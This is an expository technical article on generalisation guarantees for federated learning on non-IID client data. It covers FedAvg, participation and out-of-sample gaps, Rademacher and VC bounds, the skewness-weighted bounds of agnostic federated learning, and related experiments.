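# Generalisation guarantees for federated learning on non-IID data

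## Federated training, non-IID clients and what a generalisation bound states

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. A central server sends the clients a model, and each client improves it on its own examples and returns only the improved model or the change to it. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), by 2019 Google was using it for its Gboard phone keyboard and Apple for typing and voice features of iOS 13.

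A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how far a model's error on new data can differ from its error on its training data. Classical bounds assume IID data, meaning that every example is drawn independently from the same distribution. Federated data rarely meet this assumption. One phone owner photographs dogs and another receipts, so their examples come from different distributions, and the data as a whole are non-IID. In federated learning, "new data" can mean either new examples from the clients that took part in training or examples from clients that did not. When the clients are phones, those that did not take part can far outnumber those that did. Avent and colleagues estimate that 10⁵ to 10⁷ devices help train a typical model, out of a population of 10⁶ to 10¹⁰.

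### One round of FedAvg

Federated averaging, or FedAvg, works in rounds. McMahan and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, whose 60,000 training images they dealt out to 100 clients. That makes K = 100 clients, n = 600 examples per client and N = 60,000 examples in all. One round then goes like this:

1. The server picks some of the clients at random, typically 10 of the 100.
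2. It sends each of them the current model parameters w.
3. Each chosen client runs stochastic gradient descent on its own images. It takes a small batch, works out which change to w would lower the loss on that batch, makes a small change in that direction, and goes on to the next batch. With batches of 10 and 20 passes over the data, this comes to 1,200 updates.
4. The clients send their new parameters to the server. The images stay behind.
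5. The server averages the parameters, giving client k a weight in proportion to its number of examples n_k, and the average becomes the starting point of the next round.

The weights come from the objective that training tries to minimise, $\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\hat L_k(w)$, where $\hat L_k(w)$ is the average loss on client k's training data. This sum equals the average loss over all N examples. If every client takes a single gradient step on its full data, the weighted average of their models equals the result of one gradient step on the pooled data. With more local steps this no longer holds, because each client moves towards the minimum of its own loss.

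The average of two neural networks also need not be a good network. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit classifiers gave a bad model if they had started from different random parameters, but if they had shared a starting point, the average had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either classifier. FedAvg sends every client the same w at the start of each round, so it always averages models with a common start.

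### How clients differ

Let $P_k(x,y)$ be the distribution of inputs x and labels y on client k. Avent and colleagues classify differences between clients by which part of this distribution varies. Labels can differ in frequency. For example, kangaroos appear almost only in photos from Australia and zoos. Inputs can differ while the labelling rule stays fixed, as when two people write the same word with a different slant and stroke width. The same input can also have different labels. Two people may type the same half-sentence and want different next words, so no single prediction suits both. Finally, the same label can cover different inputs, as with parked cars in winter, which have snow on them in only some parts of the United States.

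Clients also differ in how much data they hold. McMahan and colleagues turned Shakespeare's plays into a federated dataset with one client per speaking role, 1,146 in all, and many of those roles have only a few lines.

Real data probably mix all of these, but experiments do not cover them evenly. Researchers usually make non-IID data by dividing an ordinary dataset among clients by label. For their non-IID version of MNIST, McMahan and colleagues sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 and gave each client two blocks, so that most clients held only two digits. This makes the frequency of each digit vary greatly between clients, but not its appearance. The taxonomy has hardly changed since 2019. *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (2026) works with skew in quantity, labels and features, and describes feature skew as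 much harder to quantify than label skew, partly because its definitions are ambiguous.

### Three risks and two gaps

The risk of a model is its expected loss on a distribution, and its empirical risk is its average loss on a sample. Federated learning needs three such quantities. Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, define them with the help of a meta-distribution $\mathcal Q$, a distribution from which the clients' own data distributions come. Nature first draws K clients with distributions $D_1,\dots,D_K$ from $\mathcal Q$, and then n examples $z_{k,1},\dots,z_{k,n}$ from each $D_k$. With $\ell(w,z)$ for the loss of model w on example z, the three are

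$$\hat L(w)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(w,z_{k,i}),\qquad L_{\text{part}}(w)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K \mathbb E_{z\sim D_k}\,\ell(w,z),\qquad L_{\text{pop}}(w)=\mathbb E_{D\sim\mathcal Q}\,\mathbb E_{z\sim D}\,\ell(w,z).$$

Let $\hat L$ be the empirical risk on the training data, $L_{\text{part}}$ the risk on new data from the same K clients, and $L_{\text{pop}}$ the risk on the whole client population. The out-of-sample gap is $L_{\text{part}}-\hat L$, and the participation gap is $L_{\text{pop}}-L_{\text{part}}$. Suppose a digit classifier gets 1% of its training images wrong, 3% of new images from the same 100 writers, and 7% of images from other writers. Its out-of-sample gap is 2 percentage points and its participation gap is 4. Wang, Long and Mao (2025) use the same decomposition in *Generalization in Federated Learning* and treat the sum of the two gaps as the generalisation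 error.

If all clients share one distribution, $L_{\text{part}}$ and $L_{\text{pop}}$ are the same expectation, so the participation gap is zero for every model. Yuan and colleagues prove this and also find clear participation gaps on real datasets. The out-of-sample gap can exist even when clients do not differ. Extra images per client shrink it by bringing $\hat L$ closer to $L_{\text{part}}$, but $L_{\text{part}}$ is still an average over 100 clients, and only adding clients makes that average more representative of the population.

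A federated objective can weight clients equally, or weight each client by $n_k/N$ so that every example counts the same. The two weightings coincide when all K clients hold the same amount of data. When they differ, a choice is needed, which Yuan and colleagues leave open.

The assumption that participants are independent draws from $\mathcal Q$ is questionable. Phones usually join a round only when they are idle, charging and on free wi-fi, which mostly means at night. As Avent and colleagues note, a server that recruits at a given hour therefore gets clients from particular longitudes. A theorem about $L_{\text{pop}}$ then applies to users whose phones tend to be available, who may differ from the users who receive the model.

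### PAC bounds and bounds in expectation

Most theorems about these gaps are PAC bounds, short for "probably approximately correct". Let W be the model class, the set of all predictors that the learner could output. In words, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training data, every model in W has a risk at most ε above its empirical risk. As a formula, with L for whichever risk the theorem concerns:

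$$\Pr\Big[\,L(w)\le \hat L(w)+\varepsilon \ \text{ for every } w\in W\Big]\;\ge\;1-\delta .$$

The bound is harder to prove because it must hold for every w in W. For a single classifier fixed before seeing the data, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities) gives $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2N)}$, which is 0.005 when N = 60,000 and δ = 0.05. But training uses the data to choose a w with low empirical risk. The simplest way to ensure that the bound holds despite this selection is to prove it for all of W at once, a result called uniform convergence. This can be a stronger requirement than necessary, because a complex class may still contain models that generalise well, as Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) point out in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*.

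Other theorems bound the gap in expectation, averaging over training sets and any randomness in the training, so they have no δ. *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (2024) classes them as the weaker guarantee. This matters in practice because a hospital consortium trains on one dataset, and its result can be bad even if the average over all the datasets it might have had is good. If the average absolute gap is at most 0.01, Markov's inequality (which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its mean) guarantees only that the gap is below 0.2 in at least 95% of cases.

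A good PAC bound loosens much less as the required confidence rises. In the Hoeffding example, cutting the failure probability δ from one in twenty to one in a million raises ε from 0.005 to 0.011. *Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density* (2020) accordingly reserves the term "high-probability bound" for results in which ε grows no faster than log(1/δ).

Some bounds in expectation are even weaker than the Markov example suggests. Wang and colleagues' first theorem bounds the absolute value of the average gap, so a negative gap on one draw of the data can offset a large positive gap on another. They give a high-probability version separately.

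### Rademacher complexity

How much ε has to grow for a whole class depends on how much room the class leaves for a lucky fit. Rademacher complexity measures that room. Take the N training examples and toss a fair coin for each, recording $\sigma_i=+1$ or $-1$. Search W for the model whose losses line up best with the tosses, high where the sign is plus and low where it is minus, and average the result over tosses and samples:

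$$\mathfrak R_N=\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{w\in W}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i\,\ell(w,z_i)\Big].$$

The signs are random, so any alignment the search finds is overfitting. A class with a single model has complexity 0. The maximum for losses between 0 and 1 is ½, which a class reaches if it can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

Mohri, in *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets*, gives the standard bound for IID data and losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every w in W,

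$$L(w)\;\le\;\hat L(w)+2\,\mathfrak R_N+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

The last term is the same as in the bound for one fixed classifier, and the middle term accounts for choosing among many. For the class that fits every pattern, the middle term is 1, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee. Constants differ between papers. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) includes the factor 2 in the definition of Rademacher complexity, so it does not appear in that paper's version of the inequality.

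Let Φ be the largest value of $L(w)-\hat L(w)$ over the class. Replacing one training example changes Φ by at most 1/N, so McDiarmid's inequality guarantees that Φ rarely exceeds its mean by much. This yields the confidence term in the bound.

To bound the mean of Φ, we replace the unknown risk with the average loss on a second sample $z'_1,\dots,z'_N$ from the same distribution. Φ then becomes a comparison of two samples. Since $z_i$ and $z'_i$ have the same distribution, swapping them does not change the expectation, and swapping them at random is the same as multiplying the i-th difference in loss by a random sign. Splitting the differences into two sums gives the bound $2\mathfrak R_N$. On average, a class can therefore overfit only to the extent that it contains a model whose average loss differs between two samples from the same distribution, and the class's ability to fit random signs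 measures this directly.

Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, proved the whole chain in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Their proof shows which step uses which assumption. McDiarmid's inequality needs independent examples but not identically distributed ones. They carry out the swapping step for IID data, but it also works if each $i$ has its own distribution, because each $z_i$ is swapped only with its own twin $z'_i$. The argument therefore extends to a fixed set of non-IID clients.

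As a numerical example, consider the linear predictors $x\mapsto\langle w,x\rangle$ with $\|w\|\le B$, and suppose every input satisfies $\|x\|\le r$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best possible alignment of the predictions with the signs is $\frac BN\big\|\sum_i\sigma_i x_i\big\|$. The squared length of that random sum averages $\sum_i\|x_i\|^2\le Nr^2$, because the cross terms average to zero. Hence the complexity of the predictors is at most $Br/\sqrt N$, the bound in textbooks such as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026). With a norm product Br = 10 and N = 60,000, this is 10/245, or about 0.04. For a client that trains alone on its 600 examples, the bound is 10/24.5, or about 0.41.

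The bound uses the complexity of the losses, not of the predictions. By Talagrand's lemma, if the loss changes by at most λ when the prediction changes by 1, the complexity of the losses is at most λ times that of the predictions. With λ = 1, a loss between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound puts the risk at most 0.087 above the empirical risk for the 100 clients together, and at most 0.87 above it for the lone client. The pooled figure treats the 60,000 examples as one IID sample, which is reasonable for the shuffled version of MNIST. The two-digit version needs a Rademacher complexity that weights each client's data.

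A sharper calculation would not help much here. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets*, prove upper and lower bounds for norm-bounded linear classes and describe their analysis as tight.

### VC dimension and vacuous bounds

An older measure, the VC dimension of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, applies to binary classifiers and does not depend on the data distribution. It is the largest d for which the class can label some set of d points in all $2^d$ ways. Intervals on a line have d = 2, because they can pick out every subset of two points, but no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. Linear classifiers in p dimensions have d = p + 1. The number of parameters does not reliably indicate the VC dimension, since the curves sin(ωt) have only one parameter, ω, but infinite VC dimension.

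In the form that Mohri derives from the Rademacher bound, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every w in the class,

$$L(w)\le\hat L(w)+\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(eN/d)}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a linear rule that tells odd digits from even ones belongs to a class with d = 785. At N = 60,000, the middle term is 0.37. The corresponding term for the norm-bounded class was 0.08, though that was for a gentler loss than counting errors. The VC bound is larger because it holds for every distribution of images and for weight vectors of any length.

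For a client training alone on 600 images, d exceeds the number of examples, and the same reasoning gives a term of 1.18. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it is no lower than the largest value the loss can take. With 60,000 examples, the VC bound is vacuous for any class whose dimension is above roughly 11,000.

Rademacher bounds can also become vacuous. *Towards Data-Algorithm Dependent Generalization* (2022) shows this for linear regression with squared loss. The slope of the loss grows with the permitted norm, so the bound becomes vacuous once the norm reaches the order of $N^{1/4}$, which is about 16 for N = 60,000, ignoring constants.

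A non-vacuous bound can still be weak. For example, a guarantee that a digit classifier errs on at most 95% of images is non-vacuous, even though random guessing among the ten digits errs on only 90%.

### Errors that a gap does not include

All of these theorems bound a difference between two risks. A model may have a tiny gap and be bad, and papers on federated learning study two further quantities that are easy to confuse with the gap. Write ŵ for the model that training returns. Its risk on the client population splits exactly into four parts:

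$$L_{\text{pop}}(\hat w)=\underbrace{L_{\text{pop}}(\hat w)-L_{\text{part}}(\hat w)}_{\text{participation gap}}+\underbrace{L_{\text{part}}(\hat w)-\hat L(\hat w)}_{\text{out-of-sample gap}}+\underbrace{\hat L(\hat w)-\min_w\hat L(w)}_{\text{optimisation error}}+\min_w\hat L(w).$$

Optimisation error is the gap between the training loss that FedAvg reached and the lowest achievable training loss. Convergence theorems are about this gap. Some, including those that Avent and colleagues survey, state it for the expected loss, assuming that every step uses fresh examples. On a fixed training set, they concern only the training loss. Non-IID clients can raise optimisation error considerably without harming generalisation. McMahan and colleagues trained a convolutional network with the local settings described above, and it reached 99% test accuracy after 18 rounds on shuffled MNIST. It took 173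 rounds to reach the same accuracy when most clients held examples of only two digits.

The last part, $\min_w\hat L(w)$, is the lowest training loss that a single model can reach. Suppose all 100 clients hold the same 600 photos, and 50 of them label every photo "keep" while the other 50 label every photo "delete". A model that sees only the photo gives both groups the same answer, so it is wrong on exactly half of the training examples. It is also wrong on half of the new examples, as long as both groups' new photos come from the same distribution. If the client population is split in the same way, both gaps are zero, and so is the optimisation error, since no other model does better. More data or a better optimiser would not lower the 50% error rate.

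The difficulty in this example comes from the relation between inputs and labels. When only the inputs differ and all clients share one labelling rule, Avent and colleagues consider a single global model appropriate in principle. At the other extreme, they describe clients that each hold examples of only one label. That problem may be very hard to solve with a global model, especially if the inputs carry little information, while a separate model for each client only has to output a constant.

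## Rademacher bounds for a fixed set of clients

For a single IID sample, "new data" means more draws from the same distribution, but for K different clients its meaning depends on how much weight each client gets. FedAvg gives client k the weight $n_k/N$, its share of the examples. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, doubt that these shares represent the people who will use the model. In their example, most of the training data come from expensive phones, and 70% of those phones' owners are technical users. Only 5% of the owners of other phones are technical users, and those phones are the majority worldwide, so a model trained with FedAvg's weights suits the wrong population.

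They therefore leave the weights open. Let $\lambda=(\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K)$ be non-negative weights that sum to 1, and let the target be a mixture in which a new example comes from client k with probability $\lambda_k$. With $L_k(w)$ for the risk of model w on client k and $\hat L_k(w)$ for its training loss there,

$$L_\lambda(w)=\sum_k\lambda_k L_k(w),\qquad \hat L_\lambda(w)=\sum_k\lambda_k\hat L_k(w).$$

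The method is called agnostic because its guarantee has to hold for every weighting λ in a set Λ that the designer chooses. Λ may contain one weighting or all of them, and the agnostic risk is the largest $L_\lambda(w)$ over Λ. The K clients are fixed rather than drawn from a meta-distribution, so the theorem bounds only the out-of-sample gap.

### Weighted complexity and skewness

Two quantities carry the weights into the bound. Weighted Rademacher complexity is the usual coin-tossing test, except that each example of client k counts $\lambda_k/n_k$ instead of $1/N$:

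$$\mathfrak R(\lambda)=\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{w\in W}\sum_{k=1}^K\frac{\lambda_k}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\sigma_{k,i}\,\ell(w,z_{k,i})\Big].$$

Skewness measures how far the target weights are from the data shares. It is one plus the chi-squared divergence between them:

$$s(\lambda)=1+\sum_k\frac{(\lambda_k-n_k/N)^2}{n_k/N}=N\sum_k\frac{\lambda_k^2}{n_k}.$$

Multiplying out the square gives the second form, which is easier to use. With 100 clients of 600 examples each, it reduces to $100\sum_k\lambda_k^2$. The skewness is then 1 for equal weights, 10 for equal weights on only ten clients, and 100 for all the weight on one client. Dividing N by the skewness gives a sort of effective sample size, which is 60,000, 6,000 and 600 for these three targets.

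If Λ contains every possible weighting, the largest skewness is $N/n_k$, where $k$ is the client with the least data. The preprint gives this as $1/n_k$, which must be a misprint, since 1/600 is below the minimum skewness of 1.

For a single fixed model whose loss has the same variance $v$ on every client, the variance of $\hat L_\lambda(w)$ is exactly $v\,s(\lambda)/N$, so a more skewed target is harder to estimate, and skewness is not just a by-product of the proof. In the published version, Mohri and colleagues also cite an earlier result on importance weighting that gives a lower bound in terms of skewness.

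### The proof

Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1 and the weighting λ is fixed. Let Φ be the largest value of $L_\lambda(w)-\hat L_\lambda(w)$ over the model class. If one of client k's examples changes, $\hat L_\lambda(w)$ changes by at most $\lambda_k/n_k$ for every w, and so does Φ. In the IID proof this bound is 1/N for every example, but here it increases with the client's weight and decreases with the number of examples the client has.

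McDiarmid's inequality uses the sum of the squares of these changes. Client k contributes $n_k$ terms of size $(\lambda_k/n_k)^2$, so the sum is $\sum_k\lambda_k^2/n_k$, which equals $s(\lambda)/N$. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\Phi\le\mathbb E\,\Phi+\sqrt{\frac{s(\lambda)\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Symmetrisation then bounds the mean as in the IID case, except that each example's twin in the second sample must come from the same client. The result is $\mathbb E\,\Phi\le2\,\mathfrak R(\lambda)$. (The preprint's proof drops the 2 in this line, though the theorem has it.)

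This settles the matter for one λ chosen in advance. Λ may contain infinitely many, and a union bound works only for finitely many, so the last step is to cover Λ with a finite set $\Lambda_\epsilon$. Every λ in Λ must have a neighbour λ′ in $\Lambda_\epsilon$ with $\sum_k|\lambda_k-\lambda'_k|\le\epsilon$. Proving the bound for each member of the cover with failure probability $\delta/|\Lambda_\epsilon|$ makes it hold for all of them together. Moving from λ to its neighbour changes the risk by at most ε/2 and the training loss by at most ε/2, because both sets of weights sum to 1. The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every w in W and every λ in Λ,

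$$L_\lambda(w)\le\hat L_\lambda(w)+2\max_{\lambda'\in\Lambda}\mathfrak R(\lambda')+\epsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\max_{\lambda'\in\Lambda}s(\lambda')}{2N}\ln\frac{|\Lambda_\epsilon|}{\delta}} .$$

Mohri and colleagues state the theorem with the complexity and skewness of λ itself. Since the last step of the proof goes through a neighbour of λ in the cover, the proof strictly supports only the version with the maxima over Λ, with the cover chosen inside Λ. They also need that version for the agnostic risk. When Λ contains only the vector of data shares, the skewness is 1, no cover is needed, and the bound reduces to the ordinary Rademacher bound.

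The dependence on $\sum_k\lambda_k^2/n_k$ improves on an earlier bound by Liu, Zhou and Luo (2015), whose complexity terms grow with $\sqrt N\max_k\lambda_k/n_k$. If one client has a single example and weight $1/\sqrt N$, and another has all the remaining examples and weight, the earlier expression equals 1 however large $N$ is, while the newer one shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$.

### Numbers for 100 clients

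With δ = 0.05, the confidence term for the average over all 100 clients is about 0.005, the same as for a single IID sample of 60,000 examples.

The cover works poorly for the worst client because its size grows exponentially with the number of clients. With $\epsilon=1/\sqrt N$, as the paper suggests, comparing volumes shows that $\ln|\Lambda_\epsilon|$ is at least about 480 for 100 clients and the full set of weightings. At a skewness of 100, this makes the confidence term at least 0.63.

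The cover is unnecessary in this case because, for a given model, $L_\lambda(w)-\hat L_\lambda(w)$ is linear in λ, so it is largest when all the weight is on one client. It is enough to bound this gap for each of the 100 clients with failure probability δ/100, which makes the confidence term $\sqrt{\ln 2000/1200}$, about 0.08. Mohri and colleagues give this union bound over clients in an appendix. The proof in *A Unified Framework for Fair and Personalized Decentralized Learning under Communication Constraints* (2026) also uses the worst single client for the full set of weightings, but uses a finite net for smaller sets.

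For the average of all 100 clients, however, the union bound over clients still gives 0.08 instead of 0.005, because it bounds each client separately without pooling their data. Mohri and colleagues leave open whether some other bound improves on both.

There are useful compromises between the average and the worst client. *Federated Learning with Relative Fairness* (Nakakita, Kaneko and colleagues, 2024) considers sets of client weights in which no weight exceeds $1/(\alpha K)$, and its generalisation bound also uses VC dimension and skewness. With α = 0.1 and K = 100 clients, no weight exceeds 0.1, and the agnostic risk is the average over the ten clients with the highest risk. The extreme points of this set are the $\binom{100}{10}\approx1.7\times10^{13}$ ways of choosing ten clients. A union bound over these choices depends on their number only through its logarithm, which is about 30.

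The complexity term also grows with the square root of skewness. For linear predictors with norm product Br = 10, the Cauchy–Schwarz calculation gives $\mathfrak R(\lambda)\le10\sqrt{s(\lambda)/N}$. For a class with VC dimension d, the weighted losses of all the examples form a vector. Massart's lemma bounds how well a finite set of such vectors can line up with random signs, and Sauer's lemma limits their number to $(eN/d)^d$. For error rates, this gives

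$$2\,\mathfrak R(\lambda)\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,s(\lambda)\,d\ln(eN/d)}{N}} .$$

Mohri and colleagues write the lemma for losses of −1 and +1, which doubles the scale. With d = 1,000, the terms come to:

| Target | Skewness | Confidence term | Complexity term, linear class | Complexity term, d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 100 clients | 1 | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Average of the worst ten | 10 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 1.3 |
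| Worst client | 100 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 4.1 |

The VC bound becomes vacuous at a skewness of about 6, which corresponds to equal weights on 17 of the 100 clients. It is therefore already vacuous for the worst ten clients.

For the worst client, the linear bound is 0.90, slightly more than the 0.87 for a client that trains alone. The other clients' 59,400 examples don't lower the bound because the theorem allows those clients to be unrelated to the worst one. A learner that can draw more examples from whichever client is doing badly needs less data than this bound suggests. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) uses weighted Rademacher complexity to analyse this case.

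Mohri and colleagues advise against treating every client as a separate target when there are many. Suppose the 100 clients fall into ten groups of ten, perhaps by native language. The largest skewness is then 10, and the confidence term for the worst group is about 0.02. But the guarantee covers only the average of each group, and a client that differs from the rest of its group may do much worse.

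### Where disagreement between clients appears

The confidence term depends only on the weights, the sample sizes and δ. The complexity term depends on the clients' data, but not through any distance between clients.

For binary classification, the weighted complexity does not depend at all on how much the clients' labels disagree. With labels and predictions coded as −1 and +1, the error on an example is $(1-y\,h(x))/2$. When the complexity is computed, the constant part averages to zero, and in the remaining part the label y appears only multiplied by a random sign. That product is still equally likely to be −1 or +1, so the labels drop out, and flipping every label on half of the clients leaves the complexity unchanged.

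In the earlier example, 100 clients hold the same photos, but half label everything "keep" and half label everything "delete". The bound on their gap is the same as for 100 clients who agree. Their disagreement instead raises the training error $\hat L_\lambda(w)$, whose lowest possible value under equal weights is now 50% rather than 0. So the theorem holds for arbitrarily non-IID clients, but it guarantees only that the bad result will be visible in training.

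Differences between clients matter again if the weights are wrong. If a model is evaluated under weights λ but used under weights λ′, its risk changes by $\sum_k(\lambda'_k-\lambda_k)L_k(w)$. This change is zero if the model has the same risk on every client. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Multi-Source Data* (2026) has a term of this kind, labelled "heterogeneity & weights", in its analysis.

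The theorem also extends to targets that are not mixtures of the clients. If new data come from a distribution D, Mohri and colleagues add to the bound the ℓ₁ distance from D to the nearest mixture in Λ. This distance is the total absolute difference in probability and lies between 0 and 2. If 10% of a target's images are of a kind that no client has and the rest follow one of the mixtures, the distance is 0.2. (Half the distance would be enough for losses between 0 and 1.) The extended bound is not much use as a guarantee for new clients. A new writer may produce images that almost never match, pixel for pixel, anything the old clients write. The distance is then close to 2 and the bound is vacuous, even if the handwriting looks ordinary.

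### Why the average objective can be the wrong one

More data closes the gap between training loss and risk but does not correct a badly chosen objective. Mohri and colleagues show this with two clients that hold equal amounts of data and have the same single possible input. Client 1 always has label 1. Client 2 has label 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model is therefore a single number p, the probability it gives to label 1. The loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label.

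Over both clients together, label 1 occurs three quarters of the time, so the average objective leads to p = 3/4. Client 1's loss is then ln(4/3), about 0.29, and client 2's is ½ ln 4 + ½ ln(4/3) = ln(4/√3), about 0.84. The minimax model, which minimises the larger of the two losses, has p = 1/2 and a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, on both clients. The difference for the worst client is

$$\ln\frac4{\sqrt3}-\ln2=\ln\frac2{\sqrt3}\approx0.14,$$

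and it remains with infinite data, since the calculation uses the true distributions throughout.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the goal. Client 2's loss falls by 0.14 while client 1's rises by 0.41, so the average loss gets worse. The minimax model is the one client 2 would have chosen alone, and client 1's data have no influence on it. Client 2's labels are coin tosses that no model can predict, so the only improvement is that the model no longer assigns an unjustifiably high probability to label 1.

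### From the bound to a training objective

The bound suggests keeping three things small: the worst weighted training loss, the complexity of the class and the skewness. In the preprint, Mohri and colleagues turn this into

$$\min_w\ \max_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\ \Big[\hat L_\lambda(w)+\gamma\|w\|-\mu\,\big(s(\lambda)-1\big)\Big],$$

with Λ extended to include all averages of its members. The constants γ and μ set the strength of the two penalties. With μ = 0 the maximum falls on the worst weighting in Λ. As μ grows, weightings far from the data shares lose out, and if Λ contains those shares, the objective approaches the usual average.

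The published version has a plus sign before μ, which follows the bound more literally because the bound grows with skewness. But if Λ contains all weightings and the clients have equally many examples, the maximum always puts all the weight on a single client, and the skewness is K whichever client that is. The penalty is then a constant and has no effect on training, so the minus sign seems more useful.

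Their algorithm leaves out both penalties. At each step it changes w to lower the current weighted loss, raises the weights of clients with high loss, and moves the weights back to the nearest point of Λ. For convex losses, they prove that the expected gap between the training objective after T steps and its best achievable value shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. This bounds the optimisation error and is separate from the generalisation bound. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* adapts the objective to settings with far more clients.

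### The experiments

Mohri and colleagues compared this objective with the average one on three datasets, allowing all weightings in each case. The first was Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They split its training examples into 413 people with a doctorate and 32,148 without. They also took shirts, pullovers and T-shirts from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, and made each class a separate client. They trained logistic regression on both datasets. The third dataset combined film dialogue with documents from the Penn Treebank. They trained a recurrent neural network on it to predict words and measured its performance by perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy (lower is better).

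| Test data | Average objective | Agnostic objective |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, doctorate (accuracy) | 69.6% | 71.5% |
| Adult, no doctorate (accuracy) | 82.2% | 80.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, shirts (accuracy) | 71.2% | 74.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, pullovers (accuracy) | 87.8% | 87.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirts (accuracy) | 86.2% | 84.9% |
| Documents (perplexity) | 97.0 | 86.3 |
| Conversations (perplexity) | 62.5 | 78.5 |

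Accuracy for the worst group improved in every experiment, but it fell for other groups. On Adult, it rose by 1.9 percentage points for the 413 people in the doctorate group and fell by 2.0 points for the other 32,148. A model trained only on the doctorate group reached 73.6% accuracy on that group, higher than either joint model. Overall accuracy rose only on Fashion-MNIST, from 81.8% to 82.3%, and the results for shirts in that experiment varied a lot over the 50 runs (±7.8 points for the average objective and ±6.0 for the agnostic one).

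These experiments test the objective more than the theorem. The tables report performance on test data but no training losses, so the generalisation gaps can't be calculated from them. The bound is also too loose to predict a gain of this size. For the 413 people with a doctorate, the confidence term alone is about 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points, after a union bound over the two groups.

Later results were less favourable. Wu, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *DRFLM*, tested DRFA, which minimises the same kind of worst-case loss with less communication, on the Adult and Fashion-MNIST splits. DRFA's worst-client accuracy was 71.0% on Fashion-MNIST, against 70.6% for FedAvg, and 67.3% on Adult, against 68.2%. When they flipped training labels with a probability of 30%, FedAvg did better on both datasets. FedAvg also had lower worst-client error in all nine comparisons on drug-discovery data,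 which covered three datasets and three network types.

They attribute this to label noise. A client with many wrong labels has a high training loss under any model, so the worst-case objective gives it most of the weight. They construct an example that nearly reverses Mohri and colleagues' example. Two clients have the same inputs, but near the decision boundary one client's labels are wrong more often than right. Averaged over both clients, the correct label still has a majority, and minimising FedAvg's objective recovers the true classifier in the limit of infinite data, whereas minimising the worst-case objective does not.

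I think the two examples together show that a high loss can mean either that a client has been neglected or that its labels are bad, and that we can't tell which from the training loss. Wu and colleagues address this by training on blends of pairs of examples from the same client. This raised the worst-client accuracy on Adult to 69.9% but did not beat DRFA on the clean Fashion-MNIST data.

### Bounds with a heterogeneity term

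Some more recent bounds do contain a measure of client difference. Vardhan, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning and Generalization with Mixture Data*, draw all N examples independently from one mixture of client distributions. They measure client j's difference from the mixture by the total variation distance $\gamma_j$, which is half the ℓ₁ distance and lies between 0 and 1. For losses between 0 and 1, their bound on the gap has the form

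$$\sup_{w\in W}\big|\hat L(w)-L(w)\big|\le2\,\mathfrak R_N^{(j)}+4\gamma_j+t$$

for any client j, where $\mathfrak R_N^{(j)}$ is the complexity that the class would have if all N examples came from client j, and t is a confidence term.

The term $4\gamma_j$ appears because Vardhan and colleagues replace the complexity on the mixture with the complexity on one client, which may be easier to calculate. Without this replacement, the bound needs no heterogeneity term, because a mixture is itself a distribution and the ordinary IID bound applies to N independent draws from it. The replacement is poor when the clients differ a lot. For example, a client with only two of the ten digits, equally often, has $\gamma_j=0.8$ relative to a uniform mixture of all ten, so the term is 3.2.

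They also state a sharper version in which $\gamma_j$ multiplies an upper bound on the empirical complexity, such as $Br/\sqrt N$ for linear predictors. This version does not hold in general, because its proof uses the distance between the distributions of a single example. The complexity is an average over samples of N examples, whose distributions can be much further apart. Suppose client j's inputs are all zero and 1% of the mixture's inputs have length r along one fixed direction. With Br = 10 and N = 60,000, the true complexity is about 0.0033, which exceeds the stated limit of 0.0008. The version for bounded losses still holds, because changing one example can change the empirical complexity by only order 1/N.

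For most of the paper, Vardhan and colleagues assume that one model is best for every client, which excludes the keep-or-delete kind of conflict. They drop this assumption for linear regression. Client j's labels follow its own coefficient vector $w_j^*$ plus noise of scale ζ, and the p-dimensional inputs are Gaussian with standard deviation ν in each direction. If Δ is the largest distance between two clients' vectors, the risk of the trained model exceeds that of the best single model by an amount of order

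$$\frac{p\,\zeta^2}{N}+\frac{p\,\nu^2\Delta^2}{N},$$

leaving out the dependence on δ. Disagreement between clients acts like additional label noise here, and its effect on this excess disappears as N grows.

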